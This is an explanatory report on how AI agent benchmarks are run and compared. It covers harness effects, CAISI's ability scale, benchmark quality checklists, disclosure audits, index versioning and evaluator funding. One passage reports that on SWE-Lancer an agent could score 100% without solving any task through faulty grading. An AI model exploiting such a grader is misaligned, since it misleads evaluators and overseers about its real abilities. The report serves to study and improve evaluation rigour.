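CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. That gap multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so Opus should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. The single scale hides differences between subjects. For example, DeepSeek beat Opus on all three mathematics tests.

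The main weakness of calibration is that a common harness can understate the performance of a system built for a different one. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. CAIS's results show that a harness's effect varies by model, so it can distort comparisons between models, and no single correction would fix every score. GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex, and the older GPT-5 about 25 points lower, while Opus 4.6 scored higher with Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own report.

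CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind could therefore partly reflect the harness CAISI used. But the harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also trailed by 17 points on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which don't need an agent harness.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by updating the common harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and now omits the older results from its default graph. The same month, SWE-bench's maintainers ran the current models with the same small agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the companies. An independent harness can still suit some models better than others, so evaluators should also test each model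 in its maker's own harness, much as ARC Prize reports two conditions.

### Checklists, disclosure and version numbers

An outsider who reruns a faulty test will reproduce its faults. To help benchmark authors prevent such faults, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used agent tests. One part is for checking that an agent can pass a task only if it has the skill the test is meant to measure. There they recommend, for example, clearing all traces of earlier runs, keeping answers out of the agent's reach and writing a program that proves each task can be solved. The other parts cover how accurately the test is graded and how its results are reported.

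"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied a quality checklist to ten benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, a coding test, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting software flaws, applying the checklist reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result.

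That correction is far larger than most of the gaps between vendors' results and those of outside evaluators. But it comes from one unusually complicated test, which Zhu and several of the other researchers had helped create, so other authors can't assume they would see the same gain. The checklist also can't stop a vendor from dropping tasks or picking its best run.

Readers can spot some of those choices if whoever ran the test describes it fully. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not decide which to cite. They then rated twelve benchmark papers on how well each identified the test, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. On a scale from 0 to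 1, the eight papers on agent tests averaged 0.38 and the four on older question and coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models.

One person did all the rating, and the paper says another rater might change two or three entries. Three changes of half a mark would move the agent average by only about 0.04, so the gap would remain. But the scoring of cost reporting seems inconsistent. One older paper got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported the same kind of figure and got zero. If the older paper also got zero, its group's average would fall to 0.59. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not vendors' launch announcements, so it can't show how much vendors disclose.

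Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write a file with all these details after every run. A leaderboard could then require the file with each submission, which would take vendors very little work after the initial setup.

Version numbers are the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but frequent changes make scores hard to compare over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm's coding index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. A new version can also change a ranking. On 3 September, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as giving Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, five behind Fable 5.1. Within a week, the firm had replaced one test with a harder version, added another test, and announced that the two models were tied at 53. Astra did especially well on both new components. There is no sign that the firm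 made the change to help OpenAI, but the new version ended Anthropic's lead days after both launches.

### Who pays for independent tests

Independent testing has become expensive. Attempting all 303 tasks in Artificial Analysis's September coding index three times each would have cost roughly $6,000 for Astra and $11,000 for Fable 5.1, based on the firm's average costs per task. Evaluators therefore have good reason to accept help from the companies they test.

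Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and OpenAI gave the team free credits to test its models. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000. Free credits can therefore affect which models get tested, even if they don't affect the scores. In October 2025 the team planned to maintain the leaderboard for two more years, but the project's code repository was archived nine months later.

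Artificial Analysis depends on vendors in other ways. It disclosed in a post that it had supported Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Fable 5.1, but did not say whether Anthropic had paid for it. It ranked Fable 5.1 first, but also reported that the model cost 20% more per task than its predecessor and gave more wrong answers when it did not know a fact. The firm's coding index now includes Cognition's FrontierCode and uses Cognition's software to detect cheating on it, even though Cognition's Devin is among the products the firm compares.

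CAISI does not depend on vendors for money, but it has a national interest in the results. Its mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A finding that Chinese models are eight months behind suits that purpose, and some of the evidence comes from PortBench, which outsiders cannot inspect. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights (the files needed to run it) when it came out.

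The companies can also influence what evaluators publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic could with METR's findings on their models. An evaluator that accepts this influence may see a model before release and learn things the public cannot, but readers have to trust that the company removed only confidential details.

CAISI needed no such agreement for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it could download both models and run them on its own servers. That also meant the developers could not change the models during the tests. For the American models, it had to use the vendors' online services, and it tested them with some safety filters switched off. Switching off the filters gives a better picture of what the models can do, but the public versions that customers use may score lower on tasks that trigger them.
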